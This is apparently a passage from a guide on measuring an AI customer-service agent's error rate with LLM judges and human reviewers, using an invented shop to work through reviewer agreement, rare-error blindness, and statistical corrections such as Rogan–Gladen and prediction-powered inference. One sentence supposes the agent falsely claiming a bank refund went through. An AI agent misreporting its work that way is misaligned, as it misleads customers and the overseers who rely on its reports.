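About half to three-quarters of the runs in these tests were failures or planted errors, compared with 5% at the shop. This doesn't by itself change a judge's detection or false-alarm rate, but it leaves few correct runs for measuring false alarms. Kev-4B's false-alarm rate of 12% comes from 92 successful runs and has a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%, or 650 to 1,900 false alarms a day at the shop.

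The errors are probably different too, because a company fixes the obvious failures before it releases an agent, and those that remain may be harder to recognise. Mohammadi's results support this, since the step-checking judge did much worse on an agent's own early stops than on planted ones. A coded rule that required the exact order of steps had a similar problem. It caught all 50 cases of the wrong lookup and flagged no clean runs, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real runs in which the other checks found nothing wrong.

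A confidence threshold chosen on some of a benchmark's questions can fail even on the rest of that benchmark. *To Jev or Not to Jev* used 30% of a set of questions to choose the confidence below which Jev should send a case to Opus. With this threshold, Jev sent Opus none of the other 70%, although Opus was 8.5 points more accurate.

A convincing test would run one unchanged judge on three sets of outputs from one company's agent. The first would be a random sample of live outputs, labelled by people who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts. The second would be copies of the correct outputs with planted errors of the kinds the reviewers found. The third would come from the agent's runs on a public benchmark. If the judge caught similar shares of each kind of error in the live and planted sets, companies could rely on planted errors for much of their testing. If it caught a much smaller share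 in the live set, planted errors would only give an upper limit on the share of live errors it catches.

The live sample is the expensive part of the test. Measuring a detection rate of 80% to within 10 percentage points takes about 62 wrong outputs. At an error rate of 5%, the shop would have to review about 1,240 random outputs to find that many, which would take six days and cost $6,200. To measure detection equally precisely for a kind of error that makes up a tenth of the total, the shop would have to review ten times as many outputs. Several companies would have to repeat the test with different agents, and at least one judge should come from a different developer than the agent's model.

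## How far human reviewers can serve as the standard

Human reviewers overlook things, lack information and read the same policy differently, though every human label in the shop's example has so far counted as correct. Reviewers' mistakes do more damage than a judge's, because the shop uses human labels both to estimate the agent's error rate and to measure the judge's accuracy.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors and wrongly marks 2% of correct outputs as errors. In a sample of 200 outputs with 10 errors, this reviewer would mark nine of the errors and about four of the correct outputs. The estimated error rate would be 6.4% instead of 5%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the difference.

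A team can't measure a reviewer's mistakes directly, because nobody has the right answers for live requests. The usual substitute is to have two people label the same outputs and see how often they agree.

### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs to which two reviewers give the same label. When errors are rare, it can be high even if the reviewers never find the same error. In this invented example, two reviewers each read the same 200 outputs and mark 10 as wrong:

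| | Reviewer B: right | Reviewer B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: right | 180 | 10 | 190 |
| Reviewer A: wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 190 | 10 | 200 |

They agree on 90% of the outputs but not on a single error. Cohen's kappa exposes this by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If both reviewers marked 5% of outputs as wrong at random, they would agree on 90.5% of them (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. With the reviewers' 90% agreement, it is (0.900 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05. If each had marked half the outputs as wrong, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. When each marks 5%, a kappa of about 0.8 requires 98% agreement. For example, each reviewer could mark 10 of 200 outputs, with eight marked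 by both.

One judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents that work with images, checked whether the simulated customers behaved plausibly. A person labelled 100 conversations and passed 90 of them. The judge agreed with the person on 77, but kappa was only 0.14, because the judge caught four of the ten failures and flagged 17 conversations the person had passed. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90 and had a kappa of 0.

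Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the share of outputs that are wrong even when the reviewers' accuracy stays the same. Take two reviewers who each catch 90% of errors and wrongly mark 2% of correct outputs, and whose mistakes are independent. If half the outputs are wrong, they agree on 89% and kappa is 0.78. If 5% are wrong, they agree on 95% and kappa is 0.61. The shop should keep the four counts in the table as well as kappa, since they show how many outputs both reviewers marked wrong.

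### How well people agree on agent traces

Ma and colleagues' main judge decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three experts each labelled the same 100 traces without seeing the judge's verdicts, using the same information it received, including its instructions, the criteria for success and the changes to the database. On average, two experts agreed on 89% of the traces, with a kappa of 0.78. The students who labelled the mobile-agent runs agreed about as often, on 88.4% of pairs.

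Going by these figures, the three experts were unanimous on 84 traces and split two to one on the other 16. The majority found 56 failures. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agreed with the majority on 86 traces, catching 54 of the failures and flagging 12 of the 44 successes as failures. Its kappa was 0.71, which Ma and colleagues describe as close to the experts' ceiling of 0.78.

That comparison favours the judge, because the kappa of 0.78 measures one expert's agreement with another, while the 0.71 measures the judge's agreement with a majority vote, which is usually more reliable than one expert. The average expert agreed with the majority on about 95% of traces, and the judge agreed with it on 86%. This second comparison somewhat favours the experts, because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, but it suggests that the judge had more room to improve than the two kappas imply.

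Agreement was higher still in a much more expensive study. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) collected over 67,000 labels on agents that operate desktop computers. For each step, an annotator recorded which part of the task the agent was working on, whether that part was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it. An experienced reviewer then labelled the same trace before seeing the annotator's work. The table compares the two people's agreement with the performance of one of the strongest judges tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives "yes" and "no" equal weight even when one is rare.

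| Question about each step | Kappa between two people | People's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the task? | 0.99 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that part feasible? | 0.85 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.87 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the part? | 0.94 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. A menu option may seem missing until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds both a feature and a bug to a program could count as progress or not. But people agreed with each other on these questions far more than the judge agreed with them, so ambiguity can't explain most of the gap. Only 5% of the judge's labels marked a part as infeasible, compared with 15% of the human labels.

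The shop shouldn't expect agreement this high. The annotators had at least six months of relevant experience and had passed tests in English and Linux, and only those with technical skills labelled coding tasks. They spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, after other people had removed the tasks with unclear goals. In contrast, $5 pays for only a few minutes of review, and live customers often have unclear goals.

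### When a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other

Some studies find that a judge matches human scores better than two people match each other. Part of the difference comes from averaging, so this result does not by itself show that the judge is more accurate than a person.

In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) had people rate 198 chatbot answers to requests for advice, such as how to get promoted. Three people scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how technical and how helpful it was. The model judges' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with the average human score for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness. The correlation between two people's scores was only 0.31 for technicality and 0.15 for helpfulness.

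Abeliuk and colleagues explain that averaging reduces individual noise. If one person scores an answer generously and another scores it strictly, their average is closer to the group's shared opinion than either score. The judge was compared with this steadier average, while each person was compared with another individual's noisier scores.

A rough correction is possible if each person's score is a shared opinion plus independent noise. With *r* as the correlation between two people, and three people in the average:

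correlation with one person = correlation with the average × √[(1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3]

This reduces the judges' correlations to about 0.41 and 0.28, so averaging accounts for more than half of their advantage over people. Some of the rest may come from selection, because the study reports the judge that best matched the human ratings for each quality. The judges may also have been more consistent than the raters, four of whom co-wrote the study.

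None of this shows that the model judges were right. If two people's helpfulness scores correlate at only 0.15, the question is too vague for their ratings to test a judge properly. A team with this problem should rewrite the question before comparing judges.

### Why reviewers disagree

The shop can't tell from a low kappa what to fix. Reviewers can disagree because one made a careless mistake, because one lacked expertise or evidence, or because the question has more than one defensible answer. An easy way to find out is to show both reviewers the output again and ask them to explain their labels. If one says "I didn't see that," it was a careless mistake. If one opened a payment record that the other never saw, the other lacked evidence. If both know the same facts and keep their labels, the standard is unclear.

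A second review can correct slips. If two people label all 200 sampled outputs and a third settles their disagreements, with each reviewer still catching 90% of errors and wrongly marking 2% of correct outputs, the estimated error rate falls from 6.4% to almost exactly 5%. The third person would see only about nine outputs a day, so the total cost would rise from $1,000 to about $2,050. Having someone recheck only the outputs marked as wrong would be much cheaper, but the estimate would fall to about 4.1%, because nobody would look for the errors the first reviewer missed and the second reviewer would dismiss some real ones.

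This calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If none of the three can see whether the bank returned the money, they will probably all accept the agent's false claim, and adding reviewers who can't see this either won't help. Reviewers need the full trace and access to the records, and cases that depend on special knowledge, such as tax on a foreign order, should go to someone who has it. Checks that are hard for people but trivial for a program, such as counting words, should go to the program. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people writing automatic checks for a language model, several participants distrusted their own grades on some criteria.

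When reviewers have the same evidence and still disagree, as they might about the shoes a customer had tried on, the remedy is to clarify the policy and add the case to the written standard as an example. Until the shop decides, it can record the output as disputed instead of forcing a label. It can then report the error rate as a range, as with unresolved outputs, and exclude disputed outputs when it uses human labels to measure its judge's mistakes.

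### Standards that change during reviewing

Writing a clear standard in advance is hard because people partly work out what they want by reading outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* calls this criteria drift. In its study, nine people who could program used a tool that turned their criteria and grades into automatic checks. Most worked on a model that picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

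Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun and at first rejected any output with an exception. After reading more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were. One of these two twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

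Participants also interpreted the same criterion differently. All of them wanted no hashtags among the entities, but one took this to mean that "#Nike" in a tweet shouldn't produce any entity, while another wanted the model to extract "Nike" and drop the symbol. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

The study is small, and each session lasted about an hour, so it can't show how much a trained team's standard would change over months. But even a small change could mislead the shop. If reviewers gradually stop counting a missing tracking link as an error, the measured error rate might fall from 5% to 4% even though the agent hasn't changed.

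Freezing the first version of the standard would avoid that problem but preserve any mistakes in that version. The shop could instead let reviewers revise the standard, date each version and record which version was used for each label. It could also mix 100 old outputs into the queue each month without telling the reviewers which they are. If the new labels are consistently stricter or more lenient than the old ones, the standard has changed. This check would cost $500 a month and would catch changes that nobody had noticed or written down.

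### Reviewers and rare errors

At the shop, a reviewer might read 20 outputs in a row without finding an error. Psychologists have studied how this affects people by having them search pictures for a target, such as a weapon in a bag, and varying how often it appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

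Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was no target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1). Their ability to tell targets from other things showed no clear change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners didn't differ reliably from novices.

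The true average may be smaller. Larger studies found smaller shifts, which can be a sign that journals favored small studies with striking results. More than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

For the shop, the effect would be worst among the outputs its judge passed, of which only 1.2% are wrong. Each error that reviewers find there represents many others. If they missed 30% of these errors, the shop would estimate that its judge misses 70 errors a day instead of 100. It would then believe the judge detects 85% of errors instead of 80%, even if reviewers caught every error among the flagged outputs.

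These experiments used pictures rather than traces. Caruso and colleagues describe research on a related effect that can work in the opposite direction. People sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right, and when one category became rarer, they began to include more borderline items in it. Feedback after each item reversed this, but in the search experiments feedback made people even more inclined to answer "no target." Reviewing a trace probably involves both searching and sorting. Looking for one wrong step among 40 is a search, while deciding whether a refund was reasonable is closer to sorting. Shop reviewers rarely get feedback on either. They might overlook buried errors and, as the agent improves, start to flag small lapses that they used to accept.

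People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, and only one helped. They inserted short periods in which targets were common and people received feedback, though false alarms also rose. The evidence that a second reader helps is mixed, perhaps because both readers expect to find nothing. Double reviews at the shop could therefore help less than the calculation for independent slips suggests.

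In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested a version that would be easier to use at work. They mixed pictures containing known targets with the ordinary pictures, and after each planted picture they told people that it had contained a target. In an experiment with 32 students, a quarter of the trials had planted targets. The students found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without planting, and false alarms didn't increase noticeably.

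Eye tracking showed that these students looked at about the same number of items with planting as without it, but turned first to those that resembled the most frequently planted target. In an earlier experiment, people searched for two letters, and planting only one didn't improve detection of the other. Airport security already uses a similar system, which projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags to train and monitor screeners.

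Each day, the shop could add 20 planted errors to the 200 sampled outputs, for $100. It could make them by altering correct outputs, as in the paired test of a judge, and leave them out of the error-rate estimate. About 14% of the outputs in the queue would then be wrong instead of 5%. After a week, the shop would also have 140 tests of its reviewers. If they caught 126, their detection rate would be 90%, give or take 5 points. The planted errors should cover every kind that matters, since practice on some kinds may not help reviewers find others. Planted errors are also likely to be easier to spot than real ones, so the shop should treat the 90% as an upper limit.

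### Seeing the judge's verdict first

A reviewer who opens a flagged output often sees the judge's verdict and reasons before the trace. This saves time, but the reviewer may then accept the verdict without checking it properly. An experiment by Zheng and colleagues offers weak evidence of this. When people who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its judgment, they were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases. Some may have been correcting a real mistake, so the figure doesn't measure blind deference. The experiment also tested preferences between chatbot answers, not reviews of agent traces.

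If the shop's reviewers followed a wrong verdict that often, they would confirm 323 of the day's 950 false alarms as errors and accept as correct 34 of the 100 errors that the judge missed. The measured error rate would be 7.9% instead of 5%. The judge would appear to detect 92% of errors instead of 80%, with a false-alarm rate of 7% instead of 10%. A high rate of agreement between the reviewers and the judge would hide both the mistakes in the labels and the judge's inflated scores.

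The most careful studies avoid this risk by having people label first. Ma and colleagues hid the judge's verdicts from their experts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues initially planned to have reviewers comment on an annotator's finished labels. Reviewers could point out particular faults but had trouble giving complete feedback on such long traces, so the team had them label the whole trace first and then used software to highlight the differences. Both studies followed good practice, but neither measured its benefit by testing how much seeing the earlier verdicts or labels would have changed people's own labels.

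The shop can follow the same order with little extra work. The reviewer labels the output, and the system saves the label before showing the judge's reason. If the reason points to something the reviewer overlooked, the reviewer can add a second label, but the first stays on record. The shop should also mix the 80 flagged and 120 passed outputs in random order so that the reviewer can't guess the judge's verdict from the queue. About 13% of the outputs in the mixed queue are wrong, so reviewers also see errors more often than they would if they reviewed only passed outputs.

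The shop could also measure deference directly by showing reviewers the verdict first on a random half of its flagged outputs and hiding it on the rest. Without deference, reviewers should mark about 30% of the outputs as wrong in both halves. If they followed false alarms as often as Zheng's participants were willing to change their votes, they would mark about 54% of the outputs as wrong in the half with the verdict shown. With about 65 flagged outputs in each half, the shop would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The test would take less than two days and cost $650.

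## Calibrating a judge against human labels

The shop can use human labels to improve its judge or to correct the error rate it estimates from the judge's flags. It can improve the judge by studying its mistakes and revising its instructions, which changes individual verdicts. To correct the error rate, the shop uses the labels to estimate the gap between the share of outputs the judge flags and the share that are wrong. This correction changes only the estimate, and the judge still flags the same 1,350 outputs a day.

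The labels used to revise the judge's instructions shouldn't also be used to measure its errors. If a team revises the instructions until the judge gets the labelled outputs right, the judge will do better on those outputs than on new ones, and a correction based on those labels will be too small. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that this applies even to informal changes, such as adjusting the prompt after looking at a few disagreements.

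### Improving the judge

The shop first divides its labelled outputs at random into a tuning set and a test set. It runs the judge on the tuning set, and someone reads every case where the verdict and the human label differ. The judge may have missed an error because it never received the payment record, or raised a false alarm because its instructions leave out an exception in the return policy. The team fixes these problems and reruns the judge on the tuning set, repeating this until the verdicts stop improving.

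The team should run only the final version of the judge on the test set and report the detection and false-alarm rates measured there. If the results are disappointing and the team revises the judge's instructions again, the old test set becomes part of the tuning set and the team needs new test labels.

A random sample of 200 outputs contains only about 10 errors, which is too few for tuning, so the shop should add errors from other sources. Errors that the current judge flagged are easy to collect, but they can't show what it misses. To reveal those misses, the tuning set needs errors that reviewers found in outputs the judge passed, errors that customers reported, or errors that someone planted on purpose.

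Choosing the best of many versions of a judge on the same labels also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose the shop writes ten sets of instructions that each detect 80% of errors, and tests each set on 50 wrong outputs. If the ten versions make independent mistakes, the best will appear to detect about 88%. In practice their mistakes overlap, so the overestimate is smaller. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) advises choosing the judge on separate data or, if that is impossible, applying a stricter statistical test.

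Two versions of a judge are easiest to compare on the outputs where their verdicts differ. If a new version catches eight errors that the old one missed, and misses two that the old one caught, it is probably better. But equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time.

### Correcting the count

To correct the count, the shop stops changing the judge, runs it on all of the day's outputs and notes the flag rate. People then label a random sample of the same outputs without seeing the verdicts. By comparing their labels with the verdicts, the shop estimates the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, which it needs because flags come from both wrong and correct outputs:

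flag rate = error rate × detection rate + (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate

For the shop, the flag rate is 5% × 80% plus 95% × 10%, or 13.5%, which is 8.5 percentage points higher than the true error rate. If a third of the outputs were wrong, missed errors and false alarms would cancel out, and the two rates would be equal. With more errors than that, the flag rate would be lower than the error rate.

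Solving the equation for the error rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The judge would flag 10% of outputs even if the agent never made a mistake, so the formula first subtracts 10 percentage points from the flag rate, leaving 3.5. Each percentage point of real errors adds only 0.7 points to the flag rate, so the formula then divides by 0.7, which gives an estimated error rate of 5%.

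Another correction doesn't need the judge's detection and false-alarm rates. It measures how much the judge overstates the error rate in the labelled sample and subtracts that amount from the flag rate for all outputs:

error rate = flag rate for all outputs − (flag rate in the sample − error rate in the sample)

This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, a method for combining a few true labels with many machine predictions that Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023. A later version adds a weight:

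error rate = error rate in the sample + weight × (flag rate for all outputs − flag rate in the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain difference again, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. Weights in between use the flags to adjust the human estimate a little. If the share of flagged outputs is higher in the sample than in the traffic as a whole, the sample probably also has too many errors, so the estimate should be somewhat lower. The best weight for the shop is about 0.28, which is close to the difference between the share of flagged outputs that are wrong (30%) and the share of passed outputs that are wrong (1%).

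Two possible samples of 200 outputs show how the methods behave when the true error rate is 5%. One contains too many errors and the other too many false alarms.

| Method | 14 errors (11 flagged), 19 false alarms | 10 errors (8 flagged), 23 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Plain difference | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Weighted form | 6.6% | 4.4% |

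The corrections help when the sample happens to contain a higher share of errors than the traffic as a whole, because the judge has also scored the rest of the traffic. They make the estimate worse if the judge happens to raise false alarms at a higher rate in the sample than elsewhere. Four extra false alarms can cut the Rogan–Gladen estimate by more than half. None of the methods corrects for the reviewers' mistakes.

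### When the labelled outputs differ from the traffic

The Rogan–Gladen correction is the only one of these methods that works when the labelled outputs contain a different share of errors from the traffic. It assumes that the judge's detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both. Suppose the shop labels 100 wrong and 100 correct outputs to see more of the judge's misses. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 5%. The plain difference gives 18.5%, because it assumes that the judge overstates or understates the error rate by the same amount in the labelled outputs as in the traffic. The weighted form, which assumes that the labelled outputs and the traffic have the same error rate and the same flag rate, gives about 28%.

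Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen correction. They see its main advantage as staying unbiased when the agent's accuracy in the calibration set differs from its true accuracy. In their simulation, the agent's true accuracy was fixed at 50%, while its accuracy in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate remained unbiased across that range.

But the judge's rates may change too. If the labelled outputs were mostly simple refunds, and the judge's false-alarm rate on them was 7% instead of 10%, the formula would give an error rate of 8.9%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could affect the judge differently in the two sets. They suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long answers.

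A company with live traffic can avoid this problem by labelling a random sample of it. The sample then differs from the traffic only by chance, and the company can choose the most precise method.

### How precise each correction is

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for all of these corrections. The table applies them to one day at the shop, with 10,000 verdicts and 200 random labels.

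| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.1 points |
| Plain difference | 2.2 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.5 points |
| Weighted form | 1.4 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction and the plain difference would both give the shop a less precise estimate from its 200 labels and the judge's 10,000 verdicts than it would get from the labels alone.

Most of the uncertainty in the Rogan–Gladen estimate comes from the false-alarm rate, which applies to the 95% of outputs that are correct. With about 190 correct outputs in the sample, the measured false-alarm rate has a standard error of only 2.2 points. Multiplying this by 0.95 and dividing by 0.7, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, gives 3 points of uncertainty about the error rate. The measured detection rate has a larger standard error, almost 13 points, because the sample contains only about 10 wrong outputs. But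 it adds less than one point of uncertainty to the estimate, because only 5% of outputs are wrong.

Labelling more wrong outputs would therefore hardly improve the Rogan–Gladen estimate. Lee and colleagues propose choosing the numbers of correct and wrong outputs in the calibration set that make the interval shortest. By their variance formula, the best split of the shop's 200 labels would be 13 wrong outputs and 187 correct ones, which is almost what a random sample contains.

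Their 95% interval for the shop would run from 0% to 11.7%. The Wilson interval from the same human labels, without the judge, runs from 2.7% to 9.0%. On about 6% of days, the false-alarm rate in the sample would exceed the flag rate for all outputs, so the formula would give a negative error rate.

The plain difference has a similar problem because it averages the disagreements between the judge and the reviewers, who disagree on 10.5% of outputs even though only 5% are wrong. The weighted form does better because it gives the judge's noisy verdicts little weight. According to Chen and colleagues, the weighted form with the best weight is as precise as any method can be in large samples, if people label a random sample of outputs as right or wrong.

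The benefit depends on the correlation *ρ* between the verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo gives a formula for how many purely human labels the combination is worth, where *n* is the number of labels and *N* is the number of outputs the judge has graded:

effective number of labels = *n* ÷ [1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*)]

For the shop's judge, *ρ*² is about 0.20, so 200 human labels used with it are worth about 249 used alone. Arawjo recommends a value of at least 0.4, which makes each label worth about one and a half, and advises against using a judge below about 0.2. By that rule, the shop's judge is barely worth using to estimate the error rate, even though it catches four in five errors. It may still be very useful for finding them.

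The shop can also use the formula to compare ways of improving its judge. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would make the 200 labels worth about 298, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% instead would make them worth about 266.

### When a corrected judge beats human labels

Lee and colleagues worked out when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate than the same human labels alone. They assume that the judge can grade an unlimited number of outputs. With many human labels, the condition is:

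*e*(1 − *e*) × (*d* − *a*)² ≥ *e* × *d*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *a*(1 − *a*)

Here *e* is the agent's error rate, *d* is the judge's detection rate and *a* is its false-alarm rate. The left side is largest when half the outputs are wrong, because human labels alone are least precise at that point. The right side measures the uncertainty about the judge.

A judge that is equally accurate on wrong and correct outputs must be at least 85.4% accurate, and that is enough only if the agent is wrong half the time. The required accuracy rises as the agent improves from there, reaching about 95.8% for an agent that is right 95% of the time.

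The shop's judge is far from meeting the condition, whose left side is 0.023 and right side is 0.094. At best it would tie with human labels, and only if about 43% of outputs were wrong. For the judge to meet the condition at the shop's actual error rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2%. Without that reduction, it would fail the condition even if it caught every error.

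Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, another test based on people's preferences, one of four judges met it. That judge, GPT-4.1-mini, had failed on Chatbot Arena, so whether a judge meets the condition depends on the task as well as the model. Preferences are also harder to predict than whether a refund went through. In Ning and colleagues' study of phone assistants, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with people on 97 of 100 runs. That would meet the 95.8% requirement if the judge were equally accurate on successes and failures, but the interval around its accuracy extended down to 91.5%.

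The condition applies only to the Rogan–Gladen correction. In large samples, the weighted form can't do worse than human labels alone, because the weight on the judge's labels can fall to zero.

### Whether a judge can do more than double the data

*LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data*, by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, argues that a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. The formula for the effective number of labels gives the same limit if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the agent.

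The judge's mistakes are its missed errors and its false alarms. The agent's mistakes are the errors the judge misses and those it catches. The missed errors appear in both totals, so if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the agent, it raises at least one false alarm for every error it catches. The most useful judge of this sort catches every error and raises exactly one false alarm for each. Its squared correlation with the human labels is:

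*ρ*² = (1 − 2*e*) ÷ [2 × (1 − *e*)]

The value of *ρ*² is always less than one half when the agent makes any errors, so each label combined with the judge's scores is worth less than two labels used alone. At an error rate of 5%, *ρ*² is 0.47, and the shop's 200 labels could be worth at most 380.

The calculation assumes that people label a simple random sample, not outputs chosen with the judge's help. The shop's judge makes 1,050 mistakes a day, compared with the agent's 500. Even so, reviewing separate random samples of 80 flagged and 120 passed outputs is as precise as 400 ordinary reviews, which is already above the limit of 380.

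A better judge can exceed it by much more. A judge that detects 95% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 6% would make 595 mistakes a day, still more than the agent. With the weighted form, 200 random labels would be worth about 330, but dividing the 200 reviews optimally between flagged and passed outputs would make them worth about 960. The shop would have to combine several weeks of reviews to rely on that figure, because reviewers would find an error the judge had missed only about once every four days.

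So the judge may help more by deciding where people look than by adding its verdicts to the calculation afterwards.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

When the shop tests a new version of its agent, it can reuse the judge's detection and false-alarm rates from the old version only if those rates are the same for both versions. Reusing them saves half of the human labels.

Suppose both versions are wrong 5% of the time, but the new one writes longer replies and the judge's false-alarm rate on them is 12% instead of 10%. The judge will flag 15.4% of the new version's replies. With the old rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimated error rate of 7.7%, so the shop might reject a version that is just as good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this bias grows as the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate shrinks. If the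 gap were 35 points instead of 70, the same change in false alarms would add 5.4 points to the estimated error rate instead of 2.7.

Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared calibration put it 33 points behind Qwen with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Neither 95% interval included zero. Without the correction, Gemma still scored lower, but by only 12 or 13 points. Both judges were much worse at recognising Gemma's mistakes than Qwen's.

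With separate labels for each model, the weighted form correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points, and most of its intervals excluded the true difference. Fiedler advises doubting every estimate when the judge is this poor.

Fiedler recommends measuring the gap between the judge's detection rate and its false-alarm rate for each version before using one calibration for all of them. If the gaps clearly differ, the versions need separate labels. Even if the gaps seem alike, a shared calibration can mislead. On math questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their gaps didn't clearly differ, but Gemma still scored clearly worse after the shared correction.

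Correcting a judge's verdicts can also add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots in 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data, using a tenth of the human labels for calibration. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts gave the correct ranking 86% of the time, but its corrected verdicts did so only 46% of the time. With 40% of the labels used for calibration, the corrected verdicts were right 75% of the time and the raw ones 61%. For Gemini 3 Flash, whose raw verdicts never gave the correct ranking, the correction helped even with the smaller calibration set.

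Even when a judge agrees well with people, its raw verdicts can skew a comparison if its few disagreements favour one version. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a kappa of 0.81, yet about 37% of the time, ordinary tests on its verdicts found a difference that didn't exist. The intended rate was 5%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies prediction-powered inference directly to the difference between two systems' scores. Both systems receive the same inputs, and people score both outputs for each labelled input. The share of human labels that the judge saves is roughly the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and people's score differences. Gao and colleagues found that using the same inputs was generally more precise on machine translation data.

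The shop could compare the two versions by replaying the same 200 requests through both in a copy of its systems, where no money moves. Suppose both versions fail on the same 3% of requests and each fails alone on another 2%. The standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, compared with 2.2 if each version handled a different set of 200 requests. Pairing would therefore cut the standard error by about a third without a judge. Adding the shop's judge would reduce the number of labels needed by only about another 9% if its mistakes on the two versions were independent.

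### Working with few labels

Standard error formulas are unreliable when there are few labels. Arawjo advises collecting at least 30 labels for each version or condition, and the software that accompanies the paper doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15. These numbers are too low for an agent that is usually right. At an error rate of 5%, a random sample of 30 outputs contains no errors 21% of the time, and the judge's detection rate can't be calculated from such a sample.

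A small sample can also make the judge look perfect. If the judge and the reviewers agree on every labelled output, prediction-powered inference makes no correction. Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the labels, one missed error and one false alarm, and disclosing them.

Another approach is to limit the judge's detection and false-alarm rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates both rates together with the agent's error rate, choosing the combination within those limits that best fits the labels and the verdicts. If the shop's judge flagged 8 of 10 wrong outputs and 19 of 190 correct ones, its detection rate would have to be between about 60% and 88%, and its false-alarm rate between about 8% and 13%.

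Such limits make the estimate steadier but can bias it if the true rates lie outside them. With them, the average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with other methods that don't group the outputs. This reduces the typical error by less than 5%, so the shop's 1.4 points would become about 1.3. Grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

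### Showing that the error rate is below a limit

Sometimes the shop only needs to show that the agent's error rate is below a limit, for example before letting it issue larger refunds. Feng and colleagues designed a test that uses the judge to do this. The test calculates how often the judge would flag outputs if the agent's error rate were exactly at the limit. The agent passes if the actual flag rate is lower by more than chance would explain, allowing for uncertainty about the judge's own error rates.

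If the limit on the error rate is 10%, an agent exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of 17% (10% × 80% + 90% × 10%). With 200 random labels and a 5% risk of passing an agent at the limit, the flag rate must be below about 13.1% to pass. The shop's flag rate is 13.5%, so its agent fails even though the agent's true error rate is 5%, half the limit.

The result would be different with the human labels alone. If 10% of outputs were wrong, a sample of 200 would contain 12 or fewer errors only about 3% of the time, so the agent passes with up to 12 errors. With the usual 10, it passes. The judge's false alarms have again reduced precision more than its 10,000 verdicts increased it.

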